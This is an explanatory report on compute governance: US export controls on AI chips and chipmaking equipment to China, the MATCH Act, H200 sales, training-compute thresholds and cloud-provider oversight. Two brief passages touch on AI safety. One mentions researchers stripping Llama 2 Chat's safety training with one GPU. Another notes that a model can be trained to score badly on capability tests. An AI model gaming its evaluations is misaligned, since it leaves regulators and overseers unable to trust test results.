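# Compute Governance Researchers on Controlling AI Chips and Chipmaking Equipment

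## AI chips, chipmaking machines and the case for governing compute

Governments use export controls on AI hardware to decide who abroad may obtain it. The United States has applied two kinds to China since October 2022. Chip controls cover finished AI chips, the data-centre processors that companies use to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Equipment controls cover the machines that make chips, along with their parts and servicing. Both are meant to limit a rival's compute, the computing power it has for AI. Researchers disagree about whether governments should target the machines instead of the chips.

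The argument for controlling chipmaking machines is that a country able to make its own AI chips does not need to import them. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, identifies the weak point as lithography, the step in which a machine prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. China cannot buy the newest lithography machines, but AEI expects China's several hundred older machines to be capable of printing millions of high-end processor dies in 2026, which would undercut the controls on chips as well. Equipment controls also do not stop a rival from buying chips. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would permit sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) contrasts this reversal with years of bipartisan agreement on restriction.

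The phrase "chip-level control" can be confusing because it refers both to legal rules on exporting chips and to security features in the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs it) that verify or limit what the owner does with the chip. Researchers call these features on-chip or hardware-enabled mechanisms. An export rule applies when a chip changes hands or crosses a border, while a built-in feature could keep working for years afterwards. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains why the second idea grew out of the first. Export rules rely on someone being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, detect its diversion through third countries, and stop the same buyer from renting equivalent chips over a network, but the rules themselves don't provide a way to do any of this.

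### From design to data centre

The American company Nvidia designs the H100. It held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry, Heim and colleagues mapped the supply chain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends the design to TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer that makes the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and smaller, and South Korea's Samsung had the rest. The nanometre figure once gave the size of a chip's smallest features, but it is now only a generation label, with smaller numbers for more advanced processes.

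In TSMC's factory, or fab, a thin disk of silicon called a wafer moves between dozens of machines through hundreds of steps, each adding or removing material, until it carries finished circuits. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. A new fab costs $10–20 billion, and machines make up 70 to 80 per cent of that, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. The few companies that make these machines are mostly American, Japanese or Dutch. They include Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns and cost up to nearly $400 million each.

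Fabrication is where equipment controls apply, and the difference between two generations of lithography explains much of the argument about them. ASML also sells deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of a longer wavelength and cannot print the finest patterns in a single pass. A fab can get round this by splitting one layer's pattern into several exposures, a technique known as multipatterning, at the price of extra steps and more defects. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, depended on it to make 7-nanometre chips, including AI chips for Huawei, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* recounts. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank.)

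A processor is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it, because it sits idle while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips and placing the stack next to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Advanced packaging joins the memory and processor into one unit. Nvidia's H100 uses a TSMC packaging process called chip on wafer on substrate (CoWoS). US controls on HBM cover both chips and equipment, restricting sales of the memory itself and of the tools that make the vertical connections through each stack.

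Finished chips go into servers, often eight to a machine, and the servers go into data centres. Chip controls apply when a chip or server is about to be shipped to a foreign buyer. Most AI developers don't own chips but rent them from cloud providers, a business that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate outside China. An export rule on hardware does not by itself prevent this remote access. An on-chip mechanism would span the supply chain from design to use, because the designer would have to build it into the chip for it to work in the data centre.

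Much of this chain lies outside the United States. The US government regulates it through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the rule to stop TSMC from manufacturing chips that Huawei had designed, on the ground that TSMC's process relied heavily on American equipment. American power over foreign-made chips therefore depends partly on American chipmaking machines, and any proposal to separate chip controls from equipment controls has to account for this.

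### Why these researchers chose compute

Lennart Heim is among the best-known researchers on this subject. He worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit with offices in the United States and Britain, and then at RAND, a large American policy-research institute. RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* dates his time there from January 2024 to December 2025, and GovAI's profile page, *Lennart Heim*, lists him as an adjunct fellow. Two think tanks also work on the subject. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) covers defence and foreign policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which co-published CNAS's main report on security features in chips, openly favours controls on chipmaking machines and regards access to them as the key to whether China can catch up.

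Not all of these researchers approve of US export controls. Paul Scharre of CNAS has worried that the United States acted too early, and that it would have been wiser to keep China dependent on supply chains that democracies dominate. The 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues is the fullest statement of the case for governing compute. It had 19 authors, five of them at OpenAI, which would itself be subject to such governance. They disagreed among themselves about which measures were desirable. They also said they were not endorsing existing export controls as wise or effective, and called cutting off access to compute "a blunt instrument".

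Their argument starts from the importance of compute. The amount used to train notable AI models had doubled about every six months since 2010, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Over two years, training compute therefore grew about sixteenfold. Cheaper chips accounted for a doubling, and developers buying or renting more chips accounted for the remaining factor of eight. Developers had good reason to use more compute, because a model's basic error rate falls smoothly, following a power law, as compute, data and model size increase, although performance on any particular task is harder to predict. Data and algorithms matter too, but Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than either.

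**Detectability.** Large AI installations are hard to hide. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s. A server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A site with 100,000 of these chips, which CSIS gave as the size of a leading data centre in December 2024, needs about 128 megawatts on the same basis. Heim and Konstantin Pilz estimated that only around 140 data centres of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. Such sites need permits and grid connections, and they are visible in satellite images. Heim and Pilz concede that a determined government could put one underground or inside another industrial plant. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what runs in it, and most large ones mainly hold general-purpose hardware.

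**Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it, and two users cannot occupy the same capacity at the same time. Algorithms are different because anyone can copy a published method. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict one such method, the encryption algorithm RSA. But an exporting government loses most of its power to exclude once a chip is sold, because the buyer then holds it. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Heim says that a cloud provider can cut off a dangerous customer at any time, whereas it is much harder to do anything about a chip that has left the country. Buyers who are refused chips can also smuggle them, rent them, or use larger numbers of weaker chips that the rules do not cover. A trained model is a file, so a thief can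 copy it and run it on far fewer chips than its training took.

**Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections, so they can write rules with numerical limits. They can hardly measure talent this way. For example, the United States bans sales to China of HBM with more than 3.3 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of package or stack area. By one analyst's reading, that still allows HBM2, a type of memory introduced in 2016, under strict conditions on its use, and blocks everything newer. But compute is only a rough proxy for what an AI system can do. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute used for a model like GPT-4.

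**Supply chain concentration.** Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each dominate a step that the others depend on, and newcomers cannot quickly replace them. According to IAPS, ASML needed €6 billion and 17 years of research to bring EUV to market. Of the four properties, concentration bears most directly on the choice between governing chips and governing machines. Lithography machines are physical and easy to count, and the most advanced kind has a single maker in a country allied to the United States, while exporters ship AI chips in very large numbers to buyers in many countries. Concentration is also the property most likely to fade. Sastry and colleagues noted that some analysts thought fabs could make high-end chips without EUV, at a significant loss of efficiency, and two years later AEI reported that Chinese firms were beginning to do so. Sastry and colleagues also warned that putting pressure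 on one part of the chain strengthens the incentive to build a separate chain without American involvement. Ansari concludes that governments have a shrinking period in which to exploit concentration, and that the most ambitious on-chip mechanisms may take about that long to develop.

Compute governance as a whole is limited by better algorithms, which every year reduce the compute needed for any given level of ability. Sastry and colleagues answer that the same gains help the largest users stay ahead, so controls can still reach the frontier even as older capabilities spread. That answer works much better for a government that wants to keep a lead over a rival than for one that wants to keep a specific dangerous capability out of everyone's hands. Small modifications to existing models can also matter. Researchers with $200 and a single graphics processor removed the safety training from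 Meta's Llama 2 Chat model. Heim told Wiblin that compute governance would gain some years, and according to the summary of their conversation, it would be perhaps a decade or two before a home computer could train what took a supercomputer at the time of the conversation.

### American rules from 2019 to 2025

The first major step came in 2019, when the Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of EUV chipmaking machines to China. Western governments had controlled exports of chipmaking tools since the Cold War, and from 1996 they did so through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than forty states. But Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so the United States has relied on direct agreements with the Netherlands and Japan for new restrictions.

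On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted chips and equipment together. According to CSIS, there is little point in refusing to sell chips to a country that can still buy the machines to make them. Chinese organisations could no longer buy the most capable AI chips without a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. The rules left out consumer products such as gaming chips, and Heim has had to correct the belief that the rules were about chips for tanks and rockets, which he compares to the ones in a washing machine. For equipment, BIS barred the whole of China from buying tools useful only for advanced chips. It restricted a much larger set, useful for old and new chips alike, only for particular buyers and purposes, and this distinction still shapes the system.

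BIS updated the rules on 17 October 2023. Among other changes, it extended the restrictions on AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they tried to buy. Chinese firms could still import HBM, and did so in large volumes until 2 December 2024, when BIS restricted advanced HBM for the whole of China. The restriction applied to Samsung and SK Hynix through the foreign direct product rule, since both make their memory with American machines. The same package restricted more chipmaking tools, several of them chosen to make multipatterning harder, and added 140 companies and other organisations to the Entity List, the register of buyers who need a special licence. It also exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls, which rewarded Japan and the Netherlands for cooperating.

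The Biden administration's last large measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, covered countries beyond China. It divided the world into three tiers and would have capped the number of AI chips that most countries could import. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the second Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The earlier controls on chips and equipment for China stayed in force.

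## How chip controls and equipment controls limit China's compute

China can add to its compute in four ways. As a sum for a single year:

**new compute = licensed imports + diverted chips + remote access + domestic production**

Chip controls directly reduce licensed imports, and they reduce diversion as far as officials can enforce them. Equipment controls reduce China's domestic chip production. Limiting remote access to chips requires separate rules for cloud providers.

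Chip controls and equipment controls work at different speeds. A ban on chip sales leaves every chip already in China running. Suppose Chinese companies own chips with 10 units of compute, scrap 2 units a year and add 1.5 units a year from domestic fabs. If all imports stopped, they would still have 9.5 units after one year and 7.5 after five. They would fall behind mainly because companies elsewhere kept buying newer chips.

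A ban on selling machines is even slower to take effect, because fabs keep the machines they have, so output stops growing but does not fall. Cutting off servicing works faster. The American Enterprise Institute reports that the older lithography machines China depends on need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site.

Buyers can also stockpile before a ban takes effect. The Netherlands and Japan reportedly agreed in January 2023 to restrict some lithography machines, but the Dutch government did not extend its controls to the more advanced DUV tools until September 2024. Chinese purchases of ASML's immersion machines, the best DUV type, rose from 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022 to 90 in 2024. Chris McGuire gave this count in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee. He worked on export controls at the White House and State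 Department and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

### What a sale of chips does to the sum

IAPS estimates that China will make 1–2 per cent as many AI chips as US companies in 2026. If US companies made 100 units and sold 5 of them to China, a number chosen only for illustration, China's supply would rise from 1–2 units to 6–7, leaving 95 for everyone else. The American side would go from having 50 to 100 times as much new compute as China to having about 15 times as much, ignoring diversion and remote access.

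Chinese fabs would have to raise output to 3.5 to 6 times its present level to gain as much on their own. Even if they doubled output every year, that would take roughly two to two and a half years. Selling chips at this rate would therefore cancel about two years of the delay that equipment controls imposed.

The result depends on China's domestic production being small. If China made 50 units a year, refusing to sell it another 5 would achieve little. McGuire's case for equipment controls is based on this point.

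### How many AI chips China makes

IAPS does not explain how it arrived at 1–2 per cent. AEI gives the same range, but it compares China with the whole US-led chip industry and refers to capacity rather than chips produced.

Counts of Huawei's chips look much larger. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend-class AI chips in 2025, according to AEI. Most of them contained silicon that TSMC had made and Huawei had stockpiled before US restrictions took effect, so the number is a poor measure of Chinese fabs' output. As the stockpile runs out, Huawei is aiming for 1.6 million dies in 2026. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and an AI chip can contain more than one. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million would make 800,000 chips.

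If 800,000 chips were 1–2 per cent of American output by number, US companies would be making 40–80 million a year. At an assumed $30,000 each, those would cost at least $1.2 trillion. The figures are more consistent if the percentage is adjusted for performance. McGuire estimated in November 2025 that China's best AI chip had 20 per cent of the processing power of the best American one. On that basis, 800,000 Huawei chips would have the processing power of 160,000 top American chips, and the implied US total falls to 8–16 million. Huawei may also miss its target.

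AEI also estimated how many wafers China's lithography machines could process if nothing else limited production. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, and Chinese buyers bought about 90. One machine can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million a year if it runs nonstop. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and multipatterning doubles or quadruples about a dozen of these. AEI concludes that the machines China bought in 2024 alone could support several million wafers.

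Recalculating from the same inputs gives a slightly lower figure of about 2 million wafers a year. Ninety machines make 216 million exposures a year, and each wafer needs between 92 and 116. Huawei needs only about 133,000 wafers to get 1.6 million good dies, if each wafer holds 60 large dies and 20 per cent of them work. This gap of more than tenfold suggests that something other than lithography limits Huawei's output in 2026, even though real machines stop for repairs and many of them print phone chips or older designs. AEI names memory and packaging as China's other two bottlenecks, and fabs also need etching and deposition machines that the United States restricts.

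These estimates matter more than which chip generation China has reached. SMIC is developing a 5-nanometre process without EUV machines, but AEI cites estimates that it costs 40–50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent, with as few as 20 per cent of the chips working. A company can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, up to a point. If a Chinese chip has 20 per cent of an American chip's performance, the company needs five to replace one, before counting the losses from linking more chips together. McGuire calculates from Huawei's and Nvidia's public plans that this relative performance will fall to 4 per cent by the end of 2027. A Chinese company would then need 25 chips to replace one American chip, along with the wafers, memory and electricity for all of them.

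### The gap in the equipment controls

China still buys chipmaking machines on a very large scale. In 2024 the three big American toolmakers sold it more than $20 billion worth, ASML more than $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron more than $5.5 billion. Much of this equipment makes ordinary chips for cars and appliances, which the controls were never meant to stop, but some of it also makes AI chips. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, testified at the same hearing as McGuire that every Huawei AI chip made in China depends on ASML's immersion machines (Ball 2025, *Export Control Loopholes*). He said the Dutch government lets ASML sell models such as the NXT:1980i to certain Chinese firms for making older types of chip, and the buyers then stockpile the machines or move them to advanced production lines.

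The American rules are stricter than those of the allies, as McGuire set out in November 2025:

| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced tools | Banned for all of China | Banned for all of China |
| Certain immersion lithography machines | Makes none | Allowed for many Chinese buyers |
| Less advanced tools for advanced Chinese fabs | Banned | Largely allowed |
| Servicing at advanced Chinese fabs | Banned | Largely allowed |
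| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Banned for most of them | Largely allowed |

Under this arrangement, American companies lose sales but China still gets the equipment. A congressional investigation that McGuire cites found that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese buyers that were off limits to American firms. Their total revenue from China grew by only half. The United States could close this gap by ending the exemption from the foreign direct product rule that it gave 33 allied countries in December 2024. The rule could then cover toolmakers in those countries because they rely on American parts and on chips made with American tools.

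Researchers who want tighter controls disagree about how far to go. McGuire would ban every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size that all advanced fabs use. Fabs making much older chips also use this size, and McGuire counts it as an advantage that the ban would slow China's growth in ordinary chips too. AEI proposes a narrower test based on what a machine can do, such as how precisely it lines up one exposure with the next. This test would spare tools that are useless for making advanced chips, but officials would have to update the limits as Chinese engineers found new ways to use older machines.

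Both would also restrict servicing, which is the more urgent measure by AEI's own numbers. If the machines China bought in a single year can already print many times what Huawei needs, banning further sales will not reduce its output soon. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its immersion machines running without ASML, though no government has tested this. Chinese engineers have reportedly built their own software for making 7-nanometre chips on older ASML machines, so they may also be able to do some of the maintenance.

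### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill to bring allied controls up to the American level, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Its main targets are ASML and the Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. As introduced, the bill would have banned sales of DUV machines to the whole of China and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, Tom's Hardware reported in *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, as AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records. (AIP is the American Institute of Physics.)

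The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a substitute text from the same day, gives allies more time. US agencies would have 90 days to list "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and parts that China and other countries of concern cannot make in volume and of comparable quality. They would also list the fabs in those countries that make advanced chips. Chinese toolmakers would face the same restrictions as the fabs, which addresses the gap in parts. Meanwhile, American diplomats would ask allies to adopt matching controls.

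If an ally had not done so after 240 days, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that country's exports. The department could extend the deadline once, by 60 days. The act would cover foreign machines with any controlled American content. It would also require a licence for servicing at the listed fabs, including remote diagnosis, software updates and training. Fabs in China that foreign companies already own would be exempt, and the act would expire after five years.

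Chinese companies could stockpile machines during the waiting period, and the substitute text requires officials to take steps against this. At the 2024 rate of purchase, the companies could buy about 60 more immersion machines in 240 days and almost 75 in 300.

The Dutch government's main objection to the bill, which it lobbied against in June 2026, is that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, also quotes the EU's trade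 commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that European controls are effective and have no leakage. His claim is compatible with McGuire's sales figures, because ASML's exports could comply fully with Dutch law and still supply fabs that American law puts off limits.

Germany also has a commercial interest, since two of ASML's most important suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

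### The H200 sales

While Congress considered tighter equipment controls, the Trump administration loosened the controls on chips. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the administration began reviewing licence applications one by one in January 2026, subject to security conditions, following its December 2025 decision on the H200, a chip of the same Hopper generation as the H100. The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

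Sales were slow to follow. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese companies were obtaining licences in July but almost no chips had arrived. Buyers needed approval from Beijing as well as Washington. China approved its first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Chips kept abroad still add to a Chinese company's compute, because its engineers can use them over a network.

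Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, fewer than one company's maximum allowance. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments and had no plans for more. Kress gave no reason, although new US export rules had come out the day before. The sales ended too soon to show how a steady supply would affect China's AI industry.

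### Selling chips to keep China dependent

In 2026 the administration was close to a policy of restricting chipmaking machines while selling chips to China. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it had called for new measures to close the gaps in equipment controls, and the H200 decision came five months later. Ball reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, recognised that immersion machines threaten the American lead in AI chips. Ball described access to the machines as "perhaps even more important" than access to chips, but took no position on whether the United States should sell chips to China.

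The policy makes sense if the aim is to keep China dependent on American chips in the long run. Chinese developers who can buy from Nvidia will write their software for Nvidia's chips, which leaves Huawei with fewer customers and less money for research. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Ball also accepts that chip controls endanger the worldwide base of developers that Nvidia and its American rival AMD rely on.

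But the policy works badly if the aim is to limit China's compute over the next few years, because imported chips add to the supply immediately and a ban on chipmaking equipment takes years to reduce it.

The events of 2026 also count against the idea that sales would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. Beijing decided how many H200s could enter the country, and James reported that Chinese chips had already taken over the home market by the time the first H200s arrived. A government that limits imports to protect its own chipmakers will not let foreign sales take their customers. This evidence is limited because the sales followed three years of American restrictions, which may themselves have hardened Beijing's policy. The sales cannot show whether an open market before 2022 would have kept China dependent for longer, so they do not resolve Scharre's worry that the United States acted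 too early.

McGuire argues for keeping the controls on both chips and chipmaking equipment, and tightening those on equipment. In McGuire's view, China had long wanted its own chip industry, and the difficulty of building the machines holds it back more than any lack of customers. A fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. ASML's chief executive has estimated that China needs 10–15 years to match the company's most advanced machines.

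Keeping both controls is also the most expensive choice for the United States and its allies. Each of the major toolmakers earns about 40 per cent of its revenue in China and spends part of that money on research into next-generation machines. AEI, which supports tighter controls, expects deep friction with the Netherlands and thinks China would probably retaliate. In 2025, China showed that it could retaliate by restricting exports of refined rare earths and the magnets made from them.

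## Compute thresholds and control through cloud providers

A compute threshold is a number above which a rule applies. Export officials set thresholds for chip speed to decide whether a company needs a licence to sell a chip abroad. AI regulators set thresholds for the amount of compute used to train a model to decide whether its developer must submit a report or a safety test.

### Scoring a chip

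The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has scored AI chips by total processing performance (TPP) since October 2023, under its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of about 15,800. It does twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers, so the score is the same.

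The rule restricts any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more, and some smaller chips that score less. Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for China, to stay below these limits. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 2,368.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | October 2023 limit | January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below | Below |
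| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Above | Below |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Above | Below |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Above | Above |

An H100 has almost seven times the TPP of an H20. But the H20 has faster memory, which matters more for some work. When a language model writes an answer for one user, the chip has to read the model from memory for every word or part of a word. If the model takes up 70 gigabytes, the H100 can do this at most 48 times a second and the H20 57 times. The H100 has the advantage in training and when serving many users at once.

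The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that made H200 sales possible, limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP. Officials consider exports to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They still normally refuse exports of chips that don't meet both limits. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. An independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely.

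A score for a single chip also doesn't measure how many chips a buyer has. The January rule partly addresses this by capping shipments of each product to China at 50 per cent of the number shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China, with as much processing power as 3.3 million H20s. Every eligible product has its own cap, so the rule doesn't limit China's total. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) argues that the rules, which are now designed to keep China's chips a generation behind, should instead protect the American lead in total compute.

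### Scoring a training run

A training threshold applies to the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model, regardless of which chips perform them. Heim and Koessler (2024) make the main case for it in *Training Compute Thresholds*, where they recommend it as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a regulator's attention.

The researchers defend compute thresholds largely on practical grounds. Developers plan large training runs in detail, so they can estimate the compute before they start. Tests of a model's capabilities are possible only once it exists, and a developer can train a model to do badly on them. With a given algorithm, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold ends up with a weaker model. Cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million, which few start-ups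 or universities could pay.

Compute alone is a poor measure of risk. It predicts a model's abilities only roughly, and the harm a model does also depends on who uses it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler would therefore use a compute threshold to trigger notification, testing and provisional security measures. Which restrictions stay would depend on the test results.

The size of such a run is easier to grasp in chips and days. Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak. Ten thousand chips then do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second:

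**10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days**

With 100,000 chips, the same run takes about 29 days.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Above that, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. The developer can contest the presumption. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, uses 10²⁶ operations and requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. President Biden set a US federal reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations by executive order in 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

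Fixed thresholds like these become outdated quickly. At the growth rate that Sastry and colleagues reported, training runs become ten times larger in 20 months. Better algorithms could also let developers train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that this happens gradually and that officials can adjust the threshold, which they recommend reviewing at least every couple of months. They admit that it is unclear whether to lower or raise it. Lowering the threshold keeps it tied to a given level of ability but brings in many small developers, while raising it exempts them but allows more risk.

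Distillation is a harder case because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and gain much of its ability with little compute, so the small model's training compute understates what it can do. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models will be dangerous and leave them partly to other laws. The EU can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. Such options help a domestic regulator much more than a government trying to limit a rival country, whose developers are not subject to its rules.

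The objection that has gained the most strength since 2024 concerns compute used after pre-training, the initial stage of training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent. They acknowledged that later improvements could have the same effect as 5 to 20 times more training compute, and suggested that regulators might leave a roughly tenfold margin. They also expected pre-training to become less important only slowly, if at all. Within months, developers were releasing reasoning models, which use much more compute in later training and again each time they work through a problem, and a threshold that counts only pre-training includes neither.

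Heim later put more weight on a country's total compute. In a commentary that RAND republished, Heim (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but thought the United States would keep an advantage because it owned better chips and far more of them. Companies can use those chips to train models, run them or do research. A limit on total compute covers all of these uses, and cloud providers already have figures on how much compute their customers rent.

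### What a cloud provider can see and shut off

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud providers play a role similar to that of banks, which check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. They base the proposal partly on interviews with six providers about the data they collect.

| Information | Can the provider see it? | What it shows |
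|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | Yes, but the customer can fake much of it | Who is renting |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes, and it is very hard to fake | The most compute the customer could have used |
| Power use and network traffic | Yes | Whether the chips are working together on one large job |
| Activity inside each chip | Some providers collect it | Whether the job looks like training |
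| Code, data and the model itself | Not normally | What the customer is building |

To apply a training threshold, the provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and the rental time. A customer with 1,000 H100s for 30 days can do at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the provider can rule out a 10²⁶-operation run without looking at the customer's work. Few customers rent enough chips to need a closer look. Heim and colleagues say that a 10²⁶-operation run would take about 60,000 H100s running at 34 per cent of peak speed for 90 days, although on those assumptions about 38,000 would be enough.

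For the remaining customers, the provider must work out whether the chips are training one large model or doing many smaller jobs. Software trained on chip-activity data has told ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy, but the researchers mostly ran those jobs themselves, and on much smaller systems. A 5 per cent error rate could also be too high when each mistake may mean reporting an innocent customer to the government.

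A customer can also train a model partly with one provider and finish it with another, so that neither sees a run above the threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record how fast a customer is using compute as well as the total, and share some of this information with one another. A chip that metered its own training runs could give the same information without relying on the provider. Some providers also have a reason to check less carefully, because they own or have invested in the AI company they would be checking.

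Cloud providers can cut off a customer's whole account, and already do this to customers who break their terms. But a provider cannot block one particular model without inspecting the customer's code or data. So providers can enforce limits on who rents chips, and how many, much more reliably than limits on what customers do with them.

### Renting chips to China

In August 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia would give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In response, Heim and Janet Egan of CNAS proposed in RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) that American cloud companies instead buy the chips, keep them and rent their computing power to Chinese customers. Nvidia would still sell its chips, and the cloud companies would earn rent.

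Egan and Heim argue mainly that the United States could later withdraw access to rented chips, since a provider can end a rental at any time. Providers could also check customers for links to the Chinese military. Each contract renewal would give Washington a chance to negotiate, whereas a buyer who owns chips needs new ones only every three or four years.

Renting chips to Chinese companies instead of selling them shifts compute from licensed imports to remote access, but China's total new compute stays the same while the contract lasts. A Chinese company can also keep a model it trained on rented chips after the provider cuts off its access.

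Chinese companies already rent AI chips on a large scale. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which Tan considers enough to fine-tune a leading model but far too few to train a new one. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider covers 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, these could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 86 days. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that rented chips could raise China's available compute by at least 60 per cent in 2026.

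These rentals also weaken the argument about leverage. Tan finds that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's capacity for five to seven years, whereas Egan and Heim expect a buyer to replace its chips after three or four. With contracts that long, there are few renewals to bargain over. Washington could still order an American provider to break a contract, but it has less power over a foreign company. Tan thinks Chinese firms probably prefer data centres outside the United States because American intelligence agencies can collect information more easily at home. If so, they would have little reason to move to American providers while foreign ones were available.

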